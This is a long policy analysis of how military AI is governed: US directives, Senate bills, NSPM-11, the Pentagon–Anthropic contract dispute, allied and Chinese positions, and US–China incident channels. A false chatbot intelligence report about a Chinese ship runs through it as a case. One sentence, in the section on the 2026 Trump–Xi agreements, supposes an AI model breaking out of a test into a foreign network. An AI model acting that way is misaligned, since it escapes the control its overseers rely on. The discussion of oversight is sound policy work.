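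In 2018, Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, advised against giving up the ability to launch quickly. They argued that this ability makes an enemy's planning harder and gives a president options if deterrence fails. They preferred better warning, training for the president's advisers, and forces and communications that could survive an attack. These measures would reduce the pressure on a president to launch at once but keep that option available.

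The main fear is that an enemy who knew the United States would wait might strike first. Suppose a country has 400 silo missiles with one warhead each, and eight submarines at sea that each carry 20 missiles with four warheads apiece. These numbers are close to public estimates for the United States. If a surprise attack destroyed every silo, the submarines would still have 640 warheads. An enemy would gain little by striking first, so the fear seems exaggerated for a country with such a fleet.

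Launch on warning is more reasonable for a country with few submarines, or one whose leaders could lose contact with their forces. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state afraid of a disarming attack might automate its launch process, put its weapons on higher alert or let field commanders decide. A promise to wait would be hard to keep in those conditions. Such a country should therefore protect its submarines and communications before it gives up launch on warning, or at least at the same time.

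Leaders can also choose steps they can reverse. They can launch bombers on a warning and call them back, but they can't recall ballistic missiles. Engineers could fit missiles with a device that destroys them in flight, as they do for tests, but an enemy who obtained the code that triggers it might disable a whole attack.

A delayed order would avoid that problem. During an apparent attack, the president could order submarines to fire in, say, 12 hours unless the order was cancelled. If the alarm was false, the president would still be alive and could cancel the order. If the attack was real and had killed the president, the order would stand. A false alarm might coincide with a breakdown in communications, so the submarines would need several independent ways to receive the cancellation.

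Waiting periods are much easier to adopt for conventional operations. A navy could require six hours between a decision to board a neutral ship and the boarding itself, with an exception if the ship was about to escape. The order to board should lapse unless someone confirms the evidence, because silence may only mean that nobody has checked it. This differs from the submarines' order, which should stand if nobody replies because the leaders may be dead.

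## National laws and military rules, and how far they reach intelligence

A navy can adopt or drop a six-hour wait or a second look at the manifest whenever it likes. Laws and standing rules are harder to drop, but most of those that mention military AI are about weapons, not office software like the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

How firmly an American rule binds the armed forces depends on who made it. The Pentagon must obey a statute until Congress changes it, but a bill has no legal force until it becomes law. A department directive binds everyone below the defence secretary, who can have it rewritten. A presidential memorandum binds agencies until the president or a successor withdraws it.

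### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 by Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force.

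Several requirements support that standard. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get input from its operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need this approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects.

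Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the directive does not define "appropriate". Some vagueness is reasonable, because a sailor supervising a gun that shoots down missiles can't exercise the same judgment as a planner choosing a building to bomb. But the vagueness also lets officials defend almost any arrangement, even one where an officer approves each target after 20 seconds.

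The directive's scope is the greater problem when intelligence is false. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", as well as unarmed vehicles and cyber tools. Suppose the same image-recognition program runs inside a missile and on an analyst's computer, and mistakes a school for a barracks in both. The directive requires realistic testing and data sources that staff can audit for the missile, but requires neither for the analyst's computer, even though the analyst's report may lead to a missile strike on the same school.

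Applying the human-judgment standard to intelligence software would not fix this alone, since people also made every decision about the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. The requirement for auditable data sources would have helped more, because an officer could have traced the cargo claim back to the manifest.

In NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one privately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the once obscure directive as central to an argument over whether the government has adequate safeguards for bombing with AI.

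NSPM-11 requires the new version of the directive to respect the chain of command and be reviewed every year, but it does not ask the Pentagon to extend the directive to intelligence. In a letter that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including when systems only recommend targets. Gallego also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, which could lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases or airspace. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the existing definitions of autonomous weapons, but better definitions would still not cover a chatbot that reads shipping documents.

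### The responsible AI principles and staff chatbots

The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which the defence secretary adopted in February 2020, apply to all the department's AI. They require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department tests it for those uses.

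A general-purpose chatbot fits the last principle badly because its users decide what to do with it. Testers can measure how often software finds tanks in satellite images, but they can't anticipate every question that three million people might ask a chatbot, such as whether a list of pumps and valves belongs to a nuclear programme. The department could comply by approving chatbots for specific tasks, such as translation or drafting, and forbidding analysts to use them to identify suspicious cargo until someone has tested them for that.

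Putting the principles into practice depends on a small central office and many separate organisations within the Pentagon. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sets policy, and the armed services and agencies carry it out, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. A 2022 plan gave them 64 lines of work, but the central office has had trouble with staffing and with coordinating the others. It also lost rank in August 2025, when the Pentagon had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy defence secretary.

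By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The department then reported 378 uses of AI. If the three staff had to follow them all, each would have 126, compared with about 38 for a full team. This exaggerates the load because the services do much of the work themselves, but a chatbot might count as one use even though its users give it thousands of different tasks.

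GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects can't show how common these gaps are among all 378, but they do show that the requirements developers work from may not include a department-wide principle. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) also reported that officials admitted projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

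The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. According to GAO, Hegseth defined it in the AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 partly as using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses. That definition concerns who may restrict a model, and removing restrictions does not make a model less likely to misread a manifest.

Guidance for people who use chatbots at work is less developed than the rules for weapons. In September 2023, the US Navy's acting chief information officer advised staff to review and fact-check what language models produced. The advice is sensible, but it came from one service, and CNN's sources said in 2026 that the military still had no single standard for verifying such output. A standard would need to define checking, because otherwise an analyst who read a chatbot's answer twice and found it plausible could honestly report having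 reviewed it.

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered two measures that could fill this gap. Officials had until 3 September to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and until 3 October to develop and begin training on AI's capabilities and limitations. The memorandum also requires methods for testing and verifying AI systems. But it does not direct officials to require a check of each important finding, even though a system that passes its tests will still sometimes be wrong.

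### What the Senate bills would cover

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its models led Senate Democrats to draft new rules, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). The bills therefore focus on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear launch, which were already in the news. CNN had not yet reported on the Chinese ship when the senators were drafting them.

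Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, the shortest of the three main bills, on 17 March. It would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and from using it to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis. Autonomous weapons could not use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The bill does not cover foreign intelligence reports, so an American commander could comply with it and still board the wrong ship because a report was mistaken.

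Slotkin's bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood in January 2023. Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act relies on the ethical principles and the 2022 plan as they stood on 1 January 2025. Specifying dated versions is useful because a defence secretary could no longer weaken those rules by rewriting them, but the law would also keep their flaws, including the exclusion of software that isn't part of a weapon.

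Slotkin's proposal would let the defence secretary waive the limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that a system was no more likely to produce a result its commander did not intend than trained people doing the same job in the same conditions. This comparison is fair for a single decision, but it ignores how many decisions a system makes. If crews make 1,000 identifications a year and get 0.2% wrong, they make two mistakes, while a system with the same error rate that makes 50,000 identifications would make 100. The certification would also need a "documented error rate" for people, which armed forces may not have recorded.

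Senator Gillibrand's bill comes closest to covering intelligence. It would allow AI to support analysis but not to replace accountable human judgment in decisions about force, detention or other high-consequence actions, according to *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Boarding a foreign ship could reasonably count as a high-consequence action, but the planned boarding would probably have complied because the chatbot supported analysis and people made the decisions.

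Gillibrand would also require the companies behind the most advanced models to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour to the Pentagon within seven days of finding them material. If a company learned that its model often invented links between documents, analysts could hear about it before the next report. But companies may not learn of such errors, because they normally can't see what analysts do on secret networks.

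#### Recommendations and the edge of a weapon system

Schiff's HALO Act covers AI that recommends targets or "courses of action in support of use of force decisions", but only when the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. Without that condition, the quoted phrase would include a good deal of intelligence software. A separate intelligence report therefore falls outside the bill, even if it leads directly to a strike.

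It is harder to say whether the bill covers Maven. The bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find possible targets and show them to operators. A lawyer could argue that Maven fits this definition, because a user can go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks. The Pentagon could answer that Maven is a planning tool and that the weapon is the missile. If that argument won, the bill would not cover the software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. The Senate could settle the question by naming decision-support systems in the definition.

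For systems within its scope, the bill has better provisions on evidence than the other two. Operators would have to analyse the output, and the system would have to show them the quality and sufficiency of its data in real time or nearly so. It would also have to record target data, its own logic and the operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. A warning that a building's entry was ten years old would meet the requirement about data quality. But the bill does not require operators to resolve such a warning before an attack, and at Minab staff reportedly overrode alerts about old intelligence.

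The HALO Act also requires a "designated commander" to answer for each engagement or class of engagements and to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. An officer that senior could not personally review thousands of targets in a few days and would have to approve them by class. The person who answers for a strike may therefore not have checked the evidence, as with the similar proposal by Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

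A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it misleading to suggest that these bills would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. The critic is right about intelligence, since all three bills would leave ordinary analysis largely to the department.

### The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027

Parts of these proposals have a better chance of becoming law through the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Slotkin expected the Senate committee to put her language in the act's base text, which would signal agreement between the parties. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Liang reports that its AI provisions mostly follow a different bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican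 majority accepted.

The Senate text would make the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. AI could not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets, a use Gillibrand wanted to ban.

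The committee assigned much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Trump administration had proposed cutting by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The most useful provision against false intelligence would create a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Nobody has published how often AI produces false reports in military intelligence, or at which step people catch them. If two commands each recorded 40 such reports in a year, and one caught 30 before they circulated while the other caught only ten, investigators would have a reason to compare how the two check their work. The Chinese ship incident was plainly a near miss, but it would belong in the repository only if the final text covers office chatbots. Staff would also have to recognise that AI had caused an error, which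 they can't do if nobody recorded its use.

Another section would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. This matters because an analyst who seldom works without a chatbot may lose the ability to verify its answers.

The House version is much less specific. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the details to the department. If that version prevailed, Hegseth would largely decide what the rules contained.

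Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by 15 October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still used the act's Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it had not yet become law. In recent years, Congress has usually finished the act in December. None of these AI provisions binds the Pentagon until the two chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

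### The senators' request for investigations

Days after CNN's report, Coons, Reed and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for investigations of both the ship report and the Minab strike. They wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in a letter quoted at length in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators wanted inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to have unrestricted access and to find out whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed.

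The practical reason for the access request is that a defence secretary can legally cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters. The secretary must explain the decision to Congress. The three senators belong to the minority party, so they can't compel an investigation on their own.

The letter cites public reports for both incidents, so it does not independently confirm that they happened as described. Warner's committee oversees the intelligence agencies and may know more, but the senators did not say so. They called the ship report a "potential" AI hallucination, which is more careful than many of the headlines.

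The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No office can guarantee that, with or without AI. But staff could follow a rule that before anyone circulates a report that might lead to action against another state, a second analyst must compare its main claim with the original material. The senators singled out reports that could prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary, so limiting the rule to those reports would serve their purpose without delaying every summary.

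Neither Hegseth nor Clayton appears to have answered the letter publicly, and no inspector general appears to have announced an investigation in response. A written reply or an investigation could be secret.

### Limits that AI companies set by contract

A company that sells a model to the armed forces can write limits on its use into the contract. Unlike the department's principles, a contract can be enforced by someone outside the government, though only against the parties to it. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

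On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its two limits on use, and the Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. It ended the contract, designated the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to cut ties with it, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. The Pentagon said its own guidelines already ruled out both uses. Anthropic doubted that the guidelines were strict enough, and by spring it was suing over the designation.

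In September, Warner, Reed and Coons still condemned as "harassment" the Pentagon's treatment of a leading AI company, which they did not name. Whatever the lawsuit's outcome, Anthropic could not easily get the old terms back, because the White House had by then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as directing agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

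The government has a reasonable argument that elected leaders, not a company's managers, should decide how the country fights. A commander also can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle. But a company may know better than its customers where a model fails, and customers can ignore a warning more easily than a contractual limit.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the ship report. The analyst was not using the chatbot to fire a weapon or watch Americans, and a vendor outside the classified network could hardly have checked the manifest. A contract could still help, for example by requiring the model to link each claim to a passage in the source documents. An agency could ask for this itself without giving the company any control over operations.

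NSPM-11 also bars a company from materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects staff from unannounced updates that introduce new errors. It could also delay updates that fix existing errors, so an agency would need a quick way to approve urgent corrections.

### Britain, France, NATO, China and Israel

The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, finds three different policy formulas on AI targeting among Australia's partners. It offers draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine does not yet include them. The unit is a sensible level for a verification rule because its procedures can specify who opens which document.

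British policy covers intelligence more clearly than the American directive does. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024, the ministry published JSP 936, a mandatory directive on applying its principles across defence. The directive applies to AI in general, so it covers intelligence chatbots. However, a requirement to understand an output is looser than a requirement to confirm it. A British analyst might know exactly how a language model works and still not check its output against the source documents.

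France's 2019 strategy on AI and defence requires the armed forces to respect international law, keep sufficient human control and preserve the commander's responsibility. In 2021, the French defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. The strategy also covers decision support, but "sufficient", like the American "appropriate", leaves a commander to decide how much checking is enough.

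NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, cover the alliance's AI applications generally. One of them, explainability and traceability, provides for verifying and validating applications at alliance or national level. The principles are political commitments, so no court or NATO body can penalise a member that ignores them. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so it matters whether members apply the principles to individual targets as well as to the software.

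China has published diplomatic positions on military AI rather than rules for its intelligence officers. In a 2021 paper, it called for weapon systems to remain under human control. A 2022 working paper listed the features of autonomous weapons that China considered unacceptable, such as being impossible to stop once started. If a weapon must have every listed feature to be unacceptable, the list would not cover one with a working off switch. Neither paper requires anyone to confirm what an AI system reports about a foreign ship. The Chinese military may have such a rule in its internal regulations, but outsiders can't see them.

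On paper, Israel comes closest to requiring a check of the information. Its military says that analysts must independently examine each target its software identifies and, according to a 2024 statement, verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and military directives. This requires them to check individual findings, not just test software or approve a strike. But the directives are not public, and the reports about Lavender describe officers who approved names within seconds. The rule also concerns targets, so it may not apply to a report that leads to boarding a ship.

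The table compares the main instruments. "Verification" here means checking an individual finding before acting on it, which is different from testing the software that produced it.

| Instrument | Binding? | Covers intelligence? | Requires verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, within the Pentagon | Only software in a weapon system | No, but weapons need testing and auditable data |
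| Pentagon AI Ethical Principles (2020) | Department policy, unevenly applied | Yes | No, but systems need testing for defined uses |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Yes, on national security agencies | Yes | Not in the public text |
| Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 | Yes, on intelligence agencies | Yes, without mentioning AI | No, but analysts must describe and cite sources |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No, a bill | No | No |
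| Gillibrand's bill | No, a bill | Partly, mainly for lethal targeting | Only for uncertain or anomalous outputs |
| Schiff's HALO Act | No, a bill | Only within a weapon system | Operators must analyse outputs, but need no second source |
| Fiscal 2027 defence act, Senate committee text | No sign of enactment by November 2026 | Unclear beyond weapons and targeting | No, but it requires records and an incident repository |
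| Anthropic's former contract limits | On the parties, until the Pentagon ended the contract | Only domestic mass surveillance | No |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | Yes | Understanding of outputs, not confirmation |
| French strategy (2019) | Policy, not statute | Yes, in general terms | No specific check |
| NATO principles (2021) | No, political commitments | Yes | Of applications, not individual findings |
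| Chinese papers (2021 and 2022) | No, diplomatic positions | No | No |
| Israeli military directives | Yes, according to the military | Yes, for targets | Yes, according to the military |

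## Agreements between states and crisis communication

A second analyst who reads the manifest may keep the US Navy from boarding the wrong ship, but Chinese officials have no way of knowing that the analyst exists. If that check failed and armed Americans boarded the ship, those officials would have to guess whether the boarding was a mistake or a policy. An agreement could make that easier to judge. Two governments can decide in advance what neither will do, ask each other about a suspicious ship before acting, and explain an error in time to affect the response.

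The United States and the Soviet Union did all of this during the Cold War. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the new hotline to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were heading towards the area. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were there. In a 1971 agreement, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, if either event could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China have made no equivalent promise about AI errors.

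### Declarations, summits and UN votes

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The closest thing to a general code is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023 and revised that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

Unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the declaration covers decision support and intelligence collection. Endorsing states promise to train staff to reduce the risk of automation bias, to use data sources that their own personnel can audit, and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. They do not promise to check individual findings before acting on them. The February version also repeated the 2022 pledge about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the United States removed it in November.

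The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Each summit produced a non-binding text, and the UN General Assembly has passed its own non-binding resolutions.

| Text | Date | Support | Who stayed out or voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit | February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts had not invited |
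| US-led Political Declaration | February 2023, revised in November | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia and India |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit | September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States | China |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2024 | 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions | Russia and North Korea |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions | The United States, Russia, Britain and France, among others |
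| Pathways to Action, A Coruña summit in Spain | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |

Russia's main objection is to the forum. It wants states to discuss these weapons only in an expert group in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block any text it dislikes.

China has given little public explanation for rejecting the Seoul and A Coruña texts. Its vote for the 2024 UN resolution suggests that it prefers the UN to summits run by American allies, but it had accepted the text of the first summit.

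The United States signed under Biden in 2023 and 2024 but not under Trump in 2026. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The vote on nuclear command is less worrying than it looks, because Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control in their own statements. They were probably objecting to the resolution rather than the principle. But the vote shows that these governments would rather write their own promises than accept one from states without nuclear weapons.

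Support also fell as the summits went on. The Spanish text was more specific than the 2023 call to action, asking states to set clear chains of command and share information about their national oversight, and it attracted little more than half as many signatures. Perry World House still considers AI in nuclear systems one of the more promising subjects for cooperation, partly because Cold War-style arms control treaties are unlikely to work among three major nuclear powers. It thinks critics exaggerate the risk that fast-changing technology will make an agreement outdated, because armed forces adopt new software slowly enough for the agreement to stay relevant for years.

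### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the most concrete results. China's official list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version beside China's, and the sentences are almost the same. The main difference is that the American version uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

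Neither government defined what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

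Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in preparing the channel, described it as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. That would surely include a model that broke out of a test and into a foreign network, but it might not include a chatbot that misread a shipping document, because the model would have behaved normally but made a mistake. Officials in Bessent's department do not normally know where American boarding parties are, so a useful channel would need a quick connection to the military.

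Three accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ in what they include. Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in major military operations, AsiaOne reported. Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The Chinese account quotes Xi's general wish that AI always remain under human control but does not mention military operations (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

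All three accounts could be accurate, because official summaries leave things out. But China has not published the commitment that Bessent described, so American officials would have no Chinese text to cite if they later accused Beijing of breaking it. Either government could also deny that boarding one freighter was a "major" operation.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing AI, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from a November session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

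The September visit also produced an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. This may matter more for a case like the ship, because if a boarding went wrong, Chinese commanders would need to reach American commanders whether or not AI had caused the error. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported the agreement but described the Chinese statement as "light on details". The militaries' working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November. Tserkovny's *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (2026), in the Russian magazine Profile, relayed a South China Morning Post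 report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks.

### What American and Chinese experts proposed

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more detailed proposals. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Baptista and Chen (2026) summarise the proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

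Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack a rival's nuclear command. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on nuclear systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack could not easily tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

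These rules would stop a machine from acting alone, but a person could still act on a machine's mistake. Suppose American software wrongly traces a power cut in Texas to the Chinese military, and an officer authorises a cyberattack on a Chinese grid in return. The United States would still have followed Sisson's rule, because a human started the cyberattack.

A complete ban on attacking nuclear command networks in peacetime would offer better protection, because no report, however convincing, could then justify such an attack. But spies and attackers break into networks in much the same way. Both governments would want to keep spying, and a defender who found an intruder in a nuclear command network could not be sure that the intruder was only spying.

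Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different degrees of automation. Such a definition would address the main weakness of the nuclear promises, including the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, only if it also covered the person who checks the warning.

Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Over the hotline, the first country could say that the response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Saying that it is under investigation may be the most useful because an official can do so within minutes, before anyone knows what happened and without admitting fault.

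Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The incident channel agreed two weeks later resembles Jiang's hotline, but nobody has said the military will run it.

### Rules for ships, aircraft and unmanned vessels

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other at close range, and their aircraft flew mock attacks. A collision, or a crew that mistook a mock attack for a real one, could have led to shooting. In May 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce that danger.

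The agreement sets rules that captains can follow and can see each other following. Ships must not make mock attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, shine searchlights at their bridges, or disrupt their formations. Crews announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. The navies report incidents to each other through their attachés, and officers meet every year to review the complaints. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

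By a commonly cited count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 soon after the agreement. Relations between the two countries were improving at the same time, so the rules may not explain the whole drop. They also could not stop a deliberate act. In 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

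The American and Chinese militaries have a weaker arrangement. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 mainly provides for meetings. The two militaries added non-binding rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in 2024.

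The latest annual meeting took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. The two sides reviewed how well they had followed the rules that year and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry's summary does not mention AI or unmanned vessels.

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 rules depend on somebody on the other ship being able to read a signal and answer the radio. An unmanned boat might have nobody to do either, and a captain who sees it turn towards their ship can't tell whether it is attacking, avoiding a fishing net or malfunctioning.

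New rules could require unmanned boats to identify themselves, keep a fixed distance from foreign warships and carry a radio link to a person who can answer for them. They could also specify what a navy may do with a drone it finds. In December 2016, a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea while its mother ship was nearby, and China returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, but the two governments had no agreed procedure for handling such an incident.

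Such an agreement would be easier to monitor than a promise about software. An American captain can't inspect the code of a Chinese drone boat but can check whether it stays 500 metres away. However, these rules deal with accidental encounters and would not apply to a decision at headquarters to board a merchant ship because of a report about its cargo.

### Could a call to Beijing have settled the ship case?

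In the 1993 Yinhe dispute, the United States did not believe China's truthful denials about the ship's cargo until inspectors had checked it in port, so a call alone might not have settled the matter.

A denial from Beijing is weak evidence because Beijing would probably issue one whether or not the accusation was true. Suppose American analysts think there is a 60% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts. Suppose also that Beijing would certainly deny the accusation if it were false, and would deny it 90% of the time if it were true. After a denial, the chance that the ship is carrying parts falls only to 57%.

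An offer to let inspectors aboard is much stronger evidence that the ship is clean. If Beijing would accept an inspection of a clean ship 70% of the time, and of one that isn't only 5% of the time, then acceptance is 14 times as likely when the ship is clean.

| Beijing's answer | Chance that the ship is carrying parts |
|---|---|
| Before any call | 60% |
| Denies the claim | 57% |
| Accepts an inspection | 10% |
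| Refuses an inspection | 83% |

Refusal is the dangerous result because it might make American officials more confident in a false report. China might refuse on principle, since it does not accept that another country may search its ships. With these invented numbers, about one refusal in six would involve a clean ship. Chinese officials might also need time to find out what a private company had loaded.

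A call could also have exposed a source of intelligence, because the ship report drew partly on secret intercepts. A question that named the cargo and the suspected weapons programme could have shown Beijing that American agencies were reading somebody's messages. If the senders had then changed their phones or codes, Washington would have lost that source over a false accusation.

American diplomats could have limited this damage by asking for less. They might have requested the cargo documents of several ships on the same route without saying which one interested them or why. Or they could have asked a port on the ship's route to carry out a customs inspection, which would not have required the Chinese government to answer an accusation.

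Rereading the report internally was faster than any of these, revealed nothing to Beijing and, in this case, was enough. A government should therefore check the claim against its own documents first, and call its rival only if real doubt remains.

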